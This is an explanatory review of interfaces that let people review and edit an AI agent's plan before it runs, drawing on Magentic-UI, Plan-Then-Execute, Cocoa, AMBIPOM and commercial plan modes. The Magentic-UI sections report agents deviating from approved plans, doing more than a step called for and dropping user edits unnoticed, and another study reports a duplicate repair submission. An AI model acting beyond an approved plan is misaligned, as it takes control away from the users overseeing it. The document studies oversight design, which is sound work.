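# Co-planning interfaces for reviewing and editing an AI agent's plan before it acts

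## What is a co-planning interface, and what is it meant to achieve?

A co-planning interface shows a person the steps an AI agent plans to take and lets them change those steps before the agent starts. Research groups have built several prototypes, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies now offer some form of plan review in their products. The interface is meant to help people catch mistakes in the plan, where they take a few seconds to fix, because the same mistakes in finished work may waste hours or lose money that can't be recovered.

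An agent here means a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a booking service. For example, an agent can search for a cheap flight, pick one and pay for it, while a chatbot without tools can explain how to find one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) defines such an agent as an artificial entity that perceives its context, makes decisions and acts on them.

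The plan is the list of steps, usually in plain language, that the agent proposes to follow. In co-planning, the user and the agent settle this list together. The user can edit it directly, send written feedback or answer the agent's questions. In co-execution, which comes later, they carry out the steps together, and the user corrects outputs or takes over a step. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a document editor for scientists that supports both and lets researchers assign each step to the agent or to themselves.

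Agents also differ in when they plan. Plan-then-execute agents fix the whole plan before they act. He et al. argue that this makes the task clearer to users and gives them an overall picture of what the agent will do. Other agents alternate between planning and acting. Feng et al. warn that rigidly separating the two can lead to poor results, because the plan often has to change in response to what the first steps produce. Many systems therefore start from an agreed plan and allow replanning, which means changing the remaining steps partway through the task.

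### One booking from request to result

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research, using the example of an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day. The employee types the request into a text box. A coordinating component, the Orchestrator, judges whether the request is clear enough to act on. If it isn't, the Orchestrator asks the employee a question; otherwise it writes a plan. Each step has a title, a line of detail and the name of the component that will do the work, such as the one that operates a web browser. For the shuttle, the plan might be to open the booking page, search for tomorrow's departures, choose a pick-up spot and a seat, and book.

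The employee sees this list in a plan editor, where she enters the correct booking link and specifies the pick-up spot. She could also have typed a message asking for the change, or had the system generate a new plan. The system then shows her the updated plan to review. This repeats until she presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept", and no step of the plan runs before then.

After the employee accepts the plan, the agent works through the steps in a browser that she can watch inside the interface, and a progress bar shows how far it has got. She prefers a different seat, so she interrupts, takes control of the browser, picks the seat herself and lets the agent continue. This is co-execution, which Mozannar and colleagues call co-tasking. The agent then asks her to enter her payment details and approve the booking. If something had gone wrong, the Orchestrator could have drawn up a new plan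 and asked her to approve it. At the end she traces the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle, and saves the plan because she will need the same booking again.

The user had four chances to catch an error: while reviewing the plan, in the live browser, at the payment step and in the final check. When a system offers all four, it is hard to attribute a good result to plan review unless an experiment switches plan review on and off independently of the others.

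### The four hypothesised benefits

Mozannar and colleagues describe co-planning as a way for users to do some work before the agent starts so that they have less to do later and the task is more likely to succeed. An agent may run for a few minutes to several hours, so a misunderstanding discovered only at the end wastes the whole run. The researchers hypothesize four ways co-planning could help.

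One aim is to resolve ambiguity. If an employee asks an agent to book a shuttle without saying where they want to board, a plan that names the wrong stop reveals the misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct. This works only if the misunderstanding is visible in the plan. A step that reads "select the pick-up location" would look fine to almost anyone, even if the agent went on to choose the wrong stop.

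Another is what Mozannar and colleagues call human priors, meaning what the user already knows about how to do the task. In their example, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent reasonably plans to look on Amazon, but the user may know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. The user's knowledge improves the plan even though the request was not ambiguous.

The user may also plan better than the agent in some domains. He and colleagues make a similar argument, citing earlier research in which planning experts found that language models had only a limited ability to produce workable plans on their own. This benefit seems the most likely of the four to shrink, because that research tested models that predate their 2025 paper, and today's models are considerably stronger. But even a stronger model can't account for which gate the employee likes to leave from unless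 she specifies it.

The last hypothesised benefit is oversight. The plan shows the agent's intended actions in advance, and Mozannar and colleagues expect this to allow the user to monitor the agent "less closely during task execution". The other three benefits are about getting a better plan, whereas this one is about how much attention the user pays after the plan is settled. Whether less monitoring is desirable depends on how faithfully the agent follows the plan and how many errors arise only during execution. Mozannar and colleagues raise both problems when they discuss execution, noting that a product may have sold out or that the agent may start to deviate from the agreed plan. If an employee approves "book the 8:15 shuttle", the plan alone does not prevent the agent from clicking on 8:45.

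### Calibrated trust and complacency

Calibrated trust means trusting a plan or result that is right and distrusting one that is wrong. A driver with calibrated trust follows the satnav around a motorway jam but ignores it when it sends her down a street she knows is closed. A driver who obeyed half its instructions at random would have a middling level of trust but no calibration. He et al. distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. People over-rely when they accept help from a system that is mistaken or worse at the task than they are, and under-rely when they refuse help from one that would have done better. Making users more confident in a plan is therefore not enough for co-planning. Their confidence also has to drop when the plan is bad, even if it is well written.

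Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, so that errors get past. For example, someone who used to proofread every letter finds that a spell-checker catches nearly all typing errors, stops proofreading, and sends a letter with "form" where "from" should be. Checking less is not in itself complacent, since proofreading for typos would be unnecessary if the spell-checker never missed any. Similarly, a user who watches a running agent less closely could be showing either the oversight benefit or complacency, depending on how many errors remain after the user has approved the plan.

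### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction disagreed about whether to build software agents that act on the user's behalf or better tools for users to operate by hand. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz argued for combining the two. His mixed-initiative approach assumes that automated services and users can often work together towards the user's goal. His twelve principles include asking the user when the goal is uncertain, limiting the harm from wrong guesses, and giving users an efficient way to refine an agent's work.

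His test case, LookOut, analysed the email that a user had open in Microsoft Outlook, guessed the date and time of any meeting it mentioned and filled in an appointment. The user saw the guess, corrected it if necessary and saved it. LookOut also had a rule for when to step in. From the text of the email it estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. The expected value of acting is then

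*p* × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if the user does not).

The expected value of doing nothing is calculated the same way, and at some threshold probability it equals the expected value of acting. Above that threshold, it is better to act. The threshold rises with the harm an unwanted action would do, so an agent that can spend money needs to be more certain than one that opens a calendar. LookOut also had an option between acting and doing nothing, which was to ask the user when it was less confident.

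LookOut's users corrected a finished guess that had only a few fields. An agent's plan is harder to check because it is a forecast of actions whose results nobody has seen yet.

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues list twelve challenges for agents that run on language models, drawing on research into how people establish common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that a conversation needs. Before a task, the user has to convey the goal and any preferences, and the agent has to make clear what it can do and what it is about to do. During the task, the user needs to know what the agent is doing. Afterwards, the user needs to find out whether the agent reached the goal and what else it changed, and needs some way to tell it what to do differently next time. One way they suggest for the agent to show what it is about to do is to present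 a plan and get explicit approval.

They do not recommend showing everything. In one of their examples, an agent that manages social media accounts sends its user so many updates that he misses the one that matters, which is that the agent has moved a post to coincide with a sensitive industry event. They suggest giving more detail up front about steps that would surprise the user, since steps the user already expects may need very little. Horvitz is a co-author, and five of the eight authors later co-wrote the Magentic-UI paper, so the case for co-planning comes largely from people who also build the systems.

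### Plan review in current products

Research agents, which search many sources and write a report with citations, now routinely show the user a plan. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can review and modify the plan before the research begins, and can interrupt later to change the focus. OpenAI announced the editable plan in February 2026, in a release note that Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI uses the word "edit" but does not say whether the user types into the plan or asks the agent to change it.

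Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* lists two buttons, "Edit plan" and "Start research". "Edit plan" does not open an editor. Users select it to ask for an addition or another change, according to Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*. Popular Science's *How to use Google Deep Research to save hours of time* says that users return to the chat and get a revised plan after every suggestion. Amazon's Quick Research works similarly, with a text field where users enter the changes they want, according to AWS's *Review and finalize research plan*.

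Direct editing is easier to find in coding agents, probably because the plan is often a plain text file and programmers have an editor at hand. Cursor's *Plan Mode* explains that users of the code editor can change the plan through chat or in the file itself, then click to build. Cursor's announcement of the feature says they can also add or remove individual to-dos. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that Claude Code users can send the plan back with comments or press a key combination to open it in a text editor. JetBrains lets users of its agent Junie open the saved plan file and revise the plan as many times as they like before implementation. In Salesforce's Agentforce Vibes, by contrast, the agent revises the plan from the user's feedback, and the user then clicks "Approve Plan".

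Some other coding tools have a different emphasis. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* emphasizes the questions the agent asks the user while planning. Real Python's *Using Plan Mode in Codex CLI* shows a command that makes OpenAI's coding agent write a plan before it changes anything.

Programmers usually have to switch on plan review themselves, though the coding agent described in xAI's *Plan Mode* can enter the mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous. Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions normally start in "auto mode", where a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. If the user chooses plan mode, the agent cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The user can approve the plan and review every edit by hand, or approve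 it and start auto mode, so that the agent carries it out without routine requests for permission. Anthropic lists the auto mode option first.

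## How does an edit to the plan change what the agent does?

Editing a plan changes only its text. In the prototypes covered here, a language model does most of the work of turning that text into searches, clicks and payments. How closely the agent follows an edit therefore depends on how exact the plan's format is and how often a model rewrites the user's words before the agent acts.

### Plain language or a program?

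In Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype from the shuttle example, the user and the agent work from the same plain-language list of steps. Mozannar and colleagues chose this format because people find it easy to understand, though they accept that it limits what a plan can express. A Python program would be far more flexible but harder for users to read.

They illustrate the format with a request for a CSV file (a simple spreadsheet) of the latest papers on "computer-use" from arXiv, a site where researchers post their papers. Magentic-UI produces a plan with two steps:

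| Step | Agent | Title | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WebSurfer, which operates a browser | Find the latest arXiv papers on computer-use | Search for the keyword and collect information about each paper |
| 2 | Coder, which writes and runs code | Create a CSV file from the results | Include title, authors, date, abstract and link |

Almost anyone can read this plan and notice that they don't need the abstracts. But the plan doesn't specify how many papers to collect or how recent a paper must be to count as one of the latest. A program would have to specify both, and might do so with a line like `search("computer-use", sort="newest", limit=50)`. A programmer would know exactly what to expect from that line, but most other people would learn very little from it. One participant in Magentic-UI's user study said that code could be overwhelming for people without a computer science background.

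Loosely worded steps are sometimes useful. If the search page has an unexpected layout, an agent with a plain-language instruction can look for another way in, while a fixed program might fail. But loose wording also gives the user less control. When Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI without users on three sets of test tasks, the median plan had only two steps, so the agent made most of its decisions within a step, where a user would have only a sentence or two to edit. Five of the 12 participants in the user study complained that plans were wordy and packed several ideas into one step. The plan format also cannot represent branches or parallel steps. A user who wants the agent to try a second site if the first returns fewer than ten papers can only write that condition into the step's details and hope the agent follows it.

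### From edit to action in Magentic-UI

The Orchestrator, Magentic-UI's coordinating component, has a planning mode and an execution mode. In planning mode it drafts the plan and can search the web or look up plans from earlier tasks. The user can then reword the details and add, delete or reorder steps in the plan editor.

The Orchestrator generates the updated plan from the user's edited list and any comment she has added. Editing the plan is therefore more like sending the model a marked-up draft than changing a line of code. To be sure that her change is still there, the user has to read the updated plan.

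Suppose that in the CSV example she limits step 1 to papers from the past 30 days, removes the abstracts from step 2 and accepts the result. The Orchestrator switches to execution mode, sets a counter to the start of the plan and repeats the following loop:

1. It writes a "progress ledger", a structured note that records whether the task needs a new plan, whether the current step is complete, which agent should act next and what that agent should do.
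2. If the ledger indicates that the plan no longer works, the Orchestrator goes back to planning mode, drafts a new plan and asks the user to approve it.
3. Otherwise it checks whether the current step is complete. If so, it moves the counter to the next step, or writes a final answer if there are no steps left.
4. It sends the instruction from the ledger to the agent named in the ledger, then starts again with the result.

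For the first step, WebSurfer opens arXiv, enters the search and reports what it did, along with a screenshot of the page. Once the Orchestrator judges that step complete, Coder writes a short program to create the file and runs it in an isolated container. If the program produces an error, Coder can correct it up to three times.

The agents that do the work follow an instruction the Orchestrator writes for each round, which may differ from the wording the user approved. Her 30-day limit has to be kept in the updated plan, in the instruction to WebSurfer, and in WebSurfer's choice of what to click. A capable model will usually keep such a detail. But unless the user is watching, the main check on whether the result matches her edit is the Orchestrator's judgement that the step is complete.

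### One tool call per step

The plan-then-execute study by He and colleagues used a stricter format. Its plans have up to three levels of numbering (1, 1.1, 1.1.1), and the agent turns each top-level step into exactly one tool call, using the lines underneath for the details. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and carried out its tasks in a simulation.

In one task, the user asks the agent to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The model wrote a plan with two top-level steps, one to log in and one to exchange the currencies. Step 2.1 covered the purchase and step 2.2 covered the sale, with the correct currencies and amounts. The agent made one call to log in and one to buy the euros. It had then reached the end of the plan, so it never sold the dollars.

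A reader who does not know the rule would see nothing wrong with the plan. He and colleagues call this kind of mistake a "grammar error", and on their 5-point scale of plan quality, a plan that covers the whole task but contains such an error scores 2. The user can fix it with one click. Pressing "Split step" at 2.2 moves the sale into a new step 3, with a blank heading for her to fill in, and renumbers everything after it. The agent then makes three calls. Participants learned the rule in a tutorial, and a button in the editor opened a list of all the available tools and the information each one needs.

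None of the 127 participants who had to use this plan unedited got a correct result. About half of them could inspect each tool call before it ran and give feedback on it or replace it, but they could not add a step once execution had begun. Replacing the purchase with the sale would have lost the purchase. A stronger model would not have solved this unless a single tool could make both transactions, because the limit comes from the format.

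The rule can also produce an unwanted action. In another task, the user asks for a television repair appointment, and the model's plan ends with a step to notify the user, which none of the tools can do. When the agent ran the plan automatically, it made a call for that step anyway and submitted the repair request a second time. The right edit was to delete the notification step, even though it sounds harmless.

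He and colleagues kept the rule of one tool call per top-level step because an agent that makes several calls for one step runs through them on its own, which makes it harder for people to intervene. The rule also makes an edit's effect on the number of calls predictable, since adding a top-level step adds one call and deleting one removes a call. Even so, the researchers concluded that people could not easily tell how the agent would turn a step into an action. They suggest showing the predicted tool call next to each step during planning, so users can see what an edit would do before they approve it.

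### Different kinds of edit in AMBIPOM

A third format, between a to-do list and a program, is a graph. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (Zeyu He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a research prototype that draws the plan this way. Each box is a subtask with a plain-language description, a named agent, and labelled inputs and outputs. An arrow runs from each box to any box that needs its output. For example, a plan to find the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books might have one box that looks up the chapter counts and an arrow from it to a box that calculates the average. The four available agents specialise in code, mathematics, web search and common sense.

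The researchers classify edits by mode, scope and level. The mode is structural if the user changes the graph directly, or semantic if she writes a comment for a model to interpret. The scope is either the whole plan (global) or only the boxes she has selected (targeted). The level is low for edits such as deleting an arrow, and high for edits such as merging several boxes or splitting one in two. Users can merge and split by hand or have the model do it.

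The combinations differ in how much of the plan a model gets to rewrite. If P is the current plan, P′ the revised plan and S the part that the user has selected, then:

- for a structural edit, P′ = apply(P, edits)
- for a global comment, P′ = planner(P, comment)
- for a targeted comment, P′ = planner(S, comment) ⊕ (P \ S)

Here "apply" is ordinary software that makes exactly the changes requested, and "planner" is a language model. P \ S means everything outside the selection, and ⊕ means fitting the rewritten part back into the rest.

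A structural edit has a predictable effect on the plan, whereas a direct edit in Magentic-UI passes through the Orchestrator before the user sees the plan again. With a global comment, the model can change any part of the plan, even parts the user liked. With a targeted comment, it can change only the selected part. But the new version of that part has to accept the same inputs and produce the same outputs as the old one, and the model writes it without seeing the rest of the plan. The user can also have the model merge or split boxes by selecting the boxes and the kind of change, and the model works out the new boxes and connections.

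### Do more ways of editing help?

He, Kim and colleagues compared AMBIPOM with a simpler version with nearly the same interface. The simpler version allowed only global comments and low-level structural edits. AMBIPOM also allowed targeted comments, merging and splitting. The planner ran on GPT-4o and the four working agents on GPT-4o-mini.

The 13 participants were volunteers from one industry research lab in the United States. They were experienced users of language models, and rated their familiarity at 5.9 out of 7 on average. Each of them used both versions, seven starting with AMBIPOM and six with the baseline, and solved four problems with each. The problems came in matched pairs of four types:

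- multi-step arithmetic, such as the profit from renovating and reselling a house
- a chain of lookups followed by a calculation, such as the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball award winners
- a lookup for each item on a known list, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter series
- a lookup for each item on a list that the agent first has to find, such as the average tuition at the top five universities on the West Coast

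Participants received a plan that could contain errors and had to revise it until it gave the right answer. The researchers graded the answer and also gave the plan up to three points for containing the essential steps.

| Average result | Baseline | AMBIPOM |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct final answer | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan completeness (0 to 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.16 | 8.26 |
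| Rounds of editing followed by a run | 3.62 | 3.40 |
| Individual editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of structural edits | 4.39 | 3.92 |
| Mental effort of written comments | 4.00 | 3.15 |
| Structural edits matched the user's intention (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.23 |
| Written comments matched the user's intention (1 to 7) | 5.62 | 5.77 |

Participants did slightly better without the extra kinds of edit, though the researchers had expected those edits to lead to better plans. The difference in correct answers was about four of the 52 tasks attempted with each version, which could easily be chance, and the researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was so small. The time difference was about six seconds. AMBIPOM's clearest gain was that editing felt easier. People performed about 50% more operations in the same time and reported less mental effort.

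The researchers count the lower number of rounds as support for their hypothesis that targeted comments shorten the exchange with the planner. That reading is generous, because the gap is 0.2 rounds and the two systems compared differ in more than targeted comments.

The study's explanation for the lack of improvement is that richer tools save people the effort of writing changes but require them to check that the changes fit the rest of the plan. This is plausible, but the study can't rule out simpler explanations. Plans made with the baseline already scored 2.9 out of 3, leaving almost no room for improvement, and participants had only a short demonstration and one practice task to learn the extra features. Results were better on tasks where participants used the model to merge or split boxes than on tasks where they used targeted comments. But participants chose their own methods, so harder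 problems may have prompted the targeted comments.

### How people combined the edits

Five participants chose merging and splitting with the model's help as their favourite method overall, four chose targeted comments and four chose global comments. Nobody chose editing by hand, but people kept doing it to fix details. They typically made a large change with a comment or an automatic split, then reconnected an arrow or tightened a description by hand and ran the plan again.

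Participants weighed the effort of an edit against the risk that the model would make unwanted changes. One said that with manual edits you "know what will happen but more effort", while text was easy. Another compared asking for a whole new plan to "rolling a dice" and avoided it for fear it would blow up the plan. Merging and splitting with the model's help was a popular compromise, because the user decided where the change would happen and the model did the tedious part. Seven of the 13 participants made it their first choice for changes to the plan's structure. For changes in meaning, preferences split almost evenly among the four methods.

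Ten participants reviewed and cleaned up the plan before running anything. The other three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. Running early is reasonable when the task is to look up chapter counts, where a failed run wastes a few minutes, but it would be a poor way to check a plan that spends money.

People also wrote their comments as commands. Of the 178 messages collected across both versions, 169 told the planner exactly what to change, for example to split a particular box or use the output of another. The other nine described a problem and left the solution to the planner. So participants mostly worked out the change themselves and used the planner to carry it out, even when they could have asked for a better plan in general terms.

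### Which kind of comment does a model carry out best?

He, Kim and colleagues also tested the planner without participants. They introduced known errors into 200 correct plans to produce 1,150 faulty ones, then gave the planner instructions that would correct them. The errors included a missing step, a wrong description, the wrong agent, and steps that needed merging or splitting.

Global comments produced a usable plan every time. Targeted comments did so in 1,122 of 1,150 cases, and in the rest the rewritten part no longer fitted the plan around it. Because a usable plan can still be wrong, the researchers also ran the repaired plans for the arithmetic problems. On average, 84.0% gave the correct answer after global comments, compared with 54.5% after targeted comments. The gap depended heavily on the type of repair. Targeted comments did slightly better when a step only needed a new description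 (90.0% correct against 86.0%), but much worse when a step was missing (12.8% against 86.0%). Letting the planner see the whole plan while it rewrote the selected part raised the average for targeted comments to 65.7%.

After a global comment, the planner left between 97% and 100% of the other steps unchanged, depending on the type of repair, which doesn't support the fear that such a comment will wreck the plan. The benchmark favors global comments in one respect, because its instructions named the exact step and change. But the study participants mostly wrote that way too, and when they commented on the whole plan they often referred to boxes by number.

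The researchers tried a third approach, in which the model responds to a global comment with a series of small structural edits instead of a new plan. This format would be the easiest to audit because a user can check the edits line by line. It worked well for simple changes and badly for complicated ones, because each edit depends on the model keeping track of what the earlier ones did. Only 197 of 250 attempts produced a valid series of edits, and the model failed to make the change more often than with the other approaches.

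Naturally occurring faults were much harder to repair. The researchers collected 51 faulty plans written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, and had GPT-5.4 simulate comments a user might make. Based on the reported success rates, global comments repaired about 20 of these plans and targeted comments repaired one. Many of the plans had several connected defects, so correcting one part was not enough. Such plans are becoming rarer. On the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the system could not read, while the newer GPT-5-mini wrote five faulty plans.

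### When the agent ignores an edit

A user can make a sensible change, see it in the plan, approve the plan and still not get what she asked for. In an hour-long study of Magentic-UI, twelve people ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Three of them (P3, P5 and P6) were disappointed that the system did not integrate their changes to the plan. Four others (P7, P9, P10 and P11) said it followed plans faithfully.

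Three of the 12 participants raised the problem, but Mozannar and colleagues do not report what share of edits failed. It is unclear when the failed edits took place. All three participants also changed their plans while the agent was running, and P5 said of one such change that the agent "seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". An edit made during a run has to displace work already under way, so it may be more likely to fail than one made before the user accepts the plan.

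Mozannar and colleagues partly explain why agents deviate from plans. Each of Magentic-UI's agents can take several actions within one step and, if something goes wrong, change its approach without going back to the Orchestrator. The researchers also found that agents often did more in a step than its description called for. In the CSV example, WebSurfer could have trouble with the date filter, fall back on a plain keyword search and return a list of papers that looks fine. The Orchestrator might then mark the step as complete, and the user's 30-day limit would be dropped while the plan on her screen stayed the same.

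An edit could also be lost earlier, when the Orchestrator generates the updated plan or writes its instruction to an agent. The user can catch a loss in the updated plan by rereading it before she accepts it. A loss in the instruction is harder to notice, partly because the interface collapses the record of an agent's actions once a step is complete. The user can reopen the record, but she would need a reason to do so.

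AMBIPOM makes this kind of checking more direct. Users can run one box at a time and see its output, and they can open a log that shows details such as the agent's search terms. They could then see whether the agent had applied the date limit before the next step used the result. This would not make the agent follow the edit, and if a step submits an order or sends an email, the log would show a mistake only after the agent had acted.

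## How often do users edit the plan, and what do they change?

Most people who can edit an agent's plan change something in it, but they seem to leave most of the steps alone. In the largest of three studies that gave participants an editable plan, 104 of 121 people edited at least one of six plans. In another, 16 scientists made 28 edits to plans with a total of 86 completed steps. In the third, the researchers name seven of the 12 participants as having edited a plan before the agent started. These numbers measure different things because the studies worked differently.

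### Six errands for 248 crowdworkers

For the plan-then-execute study, He and colleagues recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and kept 248 for the analysis. They dropped four people for producing more than three low-quality plans and the rest for failing attention checks. The tasks ran in a simulation, so no real money moved.

The study had a 2×2 design that varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could step in during execution. Of the participants, 121 could edit the plan and 127 had to use it as the model wrote it. In each of these groups, about half checked every tool call and the rest let the agent run on its own. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized differences between the four groups.

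Everyone did the same six tasks in random order. The researchers took them from UltraTool, a set of test problems for tool-using agents, after a small pilot in which people rated how risky each task felt.

| Task | Perceived risk | The model's plan | Edit that would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10,000 euros, then sell 5,000 dollars | High | Puts both trades in one step | Split the step |
| Repay $12,000 of credit card debt and check upcoming bills | High | Has no step to look up the full card number | Add a step |
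| Book a television repair | High | Ends with a notification that no tool can send | Delete the step |
| Set a weekday alarm and move Thursday's to the evening | Low | Correct | None |
| Book flights from London to Amsterdam and back | Low | Correct | None |
| Plan a week in Japan and find hotels within a budget | Low | Correct | None |

In the study, every high-risk task came with a flawed plan and every low-risk task with a correct one, so we can't tell whether people check a plan more closely because the task is risky or because something in the plan is wrong.

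Before starting, participants took a tutorial that used a bank balance check as its example. Those who could edit plans were able to retype any line or use buttons to add, delete and split steps. After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and they answered a similar question after execution. The researchers then graded each edited plan from 1 to 5:

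1. The plan does not cover the whole task.
2. It covers the task but contains a "grammar error", such as two actions in one step.
3. It covers the task, but at least one step would lead to the wrong kind of action.
4. The actions are right, but some details are missing or wrong.
5. The plan covers everything and has all the necessary details.

A participant's trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. Execution accuracy was a separate measure of whether the final result was correct, and it allowed for harmless extra actions, such as an additional search for flights.

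### What the crowdworkers changed

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 (86%) changed at least one plan. The other 17 approved all six plans unchanged, including the three flawed ones. Ninety people used the buttons, so at least 14 edited only by typing. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. The researchers do not report how often people retyped a line.

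Fixing the three flawed plans and leaving the other three alone required at least one split, one addition and one deletion per participant, or at least 121 of each across all 121 participants. Participants made about as many splits as needed, but about 50% more additions than needed and more than three times as many deletions. These totals don't show whether people edited the right places, and on average the plans ended up slightly worse than they started.

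Deleting was probably so common because it was easy. One click removed a step and everything nested under it, while adding a step meant choosing its place in the numbering and writing the text. The plans were also 12 to 18 lines long, and one participant called them "far, far too detailed", so some people may have been trimming lines they considered unnecessary. Others may have been moving steps, which took a deletion and an addition because the editor had no way to drag a step to a new position. It also had no undo button, so anyone who deleted the wrong line had to add it back. Participants asked for both features.

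The 124 participants who could step in during execution did so an average of 5.6 times, compared with 5.8 button presses per person in the plan editor. Of the 124, 114 (92%) tried to change at least one tool call. Participants specified the call themselves 445 times and gave the model feedback 254 times. People in this study were not obviously more willing to correct an action than a plan, although the plan figure leaves out typing and the two stages offered different numbers of things to correct.

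### What share of plans did they edit?

Of the 121 participants, 104 (86%) edited at least one of their six plans. He et al. do not report the share of the 726 plans that participants edited. It could be anywhere from 14%, if each editor changed only one plan, to 86%, if each changed all six.

The true share could easily be in the lower part of that range. Suppose everyone edits each plan with the same probability *q*, and whether they edit one plan has no bearing on the next. The share of people who edit at least one of six plans is then

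1 − (1 − *q*)⁶

The share of people who edit at least one plan reaches 86% when *q*, the chance that a person edits any one plan, is only about 28%. The 28% is only an illustration, because real participants differed from one another and some plans invited more changes than others. But it shows that a study can correctly report that 86% of people edited a plan even if people approved most plans unchanged.

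Readers should be able to calculate the actual share from *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which provides the study's code and data under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. According to its description, the dataset also includes records of how users interacted with the agents. A count of edits for each task would be more informative than the overall share, because it would separate edits to the three flawed plans from edits to the three correct ones.

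### Sixteen scientists with their own questions

Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa, the document editor for scientists, in 90-minute sessions between October and December 2024. The participants were 14 doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers in computer science and related fields. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could search millions of papers through Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.

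Participants brought a document from one of their own research projects. The first author picked two questions from it and checked with the participant that both were unsolved and similar in scope. The participant worked on one question with Cocoa and the other with a chat window connected to the same underlying agent. To learn Cocoa, participants watched a six-minute video and practised for about ten minutes. They then had 25 minutes to work on their question while thinking aloud on a video call with the first author.

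In Cocoa, the agent offers a few plans, and the one the user picks appears in the document as a bulleted list. Users can edit the text of a step directly, add or delete steps, and reassign steps between themselves and the agent. Participants completed 86 steps with Cocoa. They edited steps 28 times, reassigned 15 steps, added 12 and deleted four. The 28 edits equal 32.6% of the completed steps, which matches the figure in the paper's text. A table in the paper gives 36.5%, but this looks like a misprint.

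Feng and colleagues conclude that participants accepted most of the agent's steps as they were. That is a fair reading, but the counts have some quirks:

- Picking one plan out of several is a way of rejecting the others, and it does not count as an edit.
- Cocoa replaces the later steps of a plan if the user changes an earlier one so much that the rest no longer fits. This happened 14 times, so some edits changed more of the plan than the count suggests.
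- The percentages use completed steps as the denominator. A step that someone deleted before it ran presumably isn't among the 86, while a step that someone added and ran presumably is.

The main complication is that the counts combine edits people made before anything ran with edits they made later. Cocoa lets people run one step, look at the result and then change the rest of the plan, and at least some of the edits were made this way. One participant read the agent's summaries of several papers and then added a step asking it to suggest what to do next. Another reran a paper search to cover the venues they preferred, which led to further changes in the plan. A third deleted a search for papers on autonomous vehicles because it was a distraction from their question.

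The study setting also affected the reassignments. Cocoa assigns some steps to the user by default, mostly ones that need judgement, and most participants reassigned these to the agent. One was curious about "how the bot does it", and another said they didn't have enough time to do the steps themselves. When seven of the participants later used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves.

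### Twelve users with three tasks at once

The Magentic-UI study had the fewest participants and no count of edits. Mozannar and colleagues recruited 12 people who were familiar with agents but had never used Magentic-UI. Ten had used a research agent in the past 30 days, and six had used an agent that operates a computer. After an orientation and a demonstration, participants watched the system do a practice task, then ran the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks while thinking aloud. They also filled in a usability questionnaire and gave an interview. The researchers ran their other tests on GPT-4o and o4-mini but do not say which model these participants used.

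Mozannar and colleagues report that participants "often edited the plan before execution", usually to add their own preferences, and list seven people in support. They also list ten people who changed the plan while the agent was running, with mixed success. Six people are on both lists, and only one of the 12 participants, P1, is on neither. P1 described being "quite lenient on the plans" because they were using the interface for the first time and did not know exactly how it worked.

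More people changed the plan during the run than before it, which suggests that they often noticed what they wanted only after seeing the agent work. But the lists are weak evidence of how often people edit plans, because the researchers name participants to support a theme, as is normal in a qualitative study, and do not claim that the other five left every plan untouched. They also do not report how many of the 36 or more plans people edited, or how many changes they made to each.

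### Why the rates cannot be compared

Studies count plan edits differently. If a user receives six plans of five steps each and rewords one step in one plan, she would count in the crowdworker study as a person who edited a plan, and a group of such users would have an edit rate of 100%. By the count used for Cocoa, she would have edited one step in 30, or about 3%. In the Magentic-UI paper, her edit would appear only if the researchers mentioned her.

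| | He and colleagues | Feng and colleagues (Cocoa) | Mozannar and colleagues (Magentic-UI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could edit | 121 | 16 | 12 |
| Model | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | Not specified |
| Tasks | Six set errands in a simulation | One question from their own research | Three set tasks on live websites |
| Result | 104 people edited at least one plan | 28 edits, 86 completed steps | Seven people named as editing before the run |
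| Unit | Person, over six plans | Step | Person named in support of a theme |
| When they edited | Before execution | Before execution and between steps | Before execution; ten people named as changing the plan during the run |

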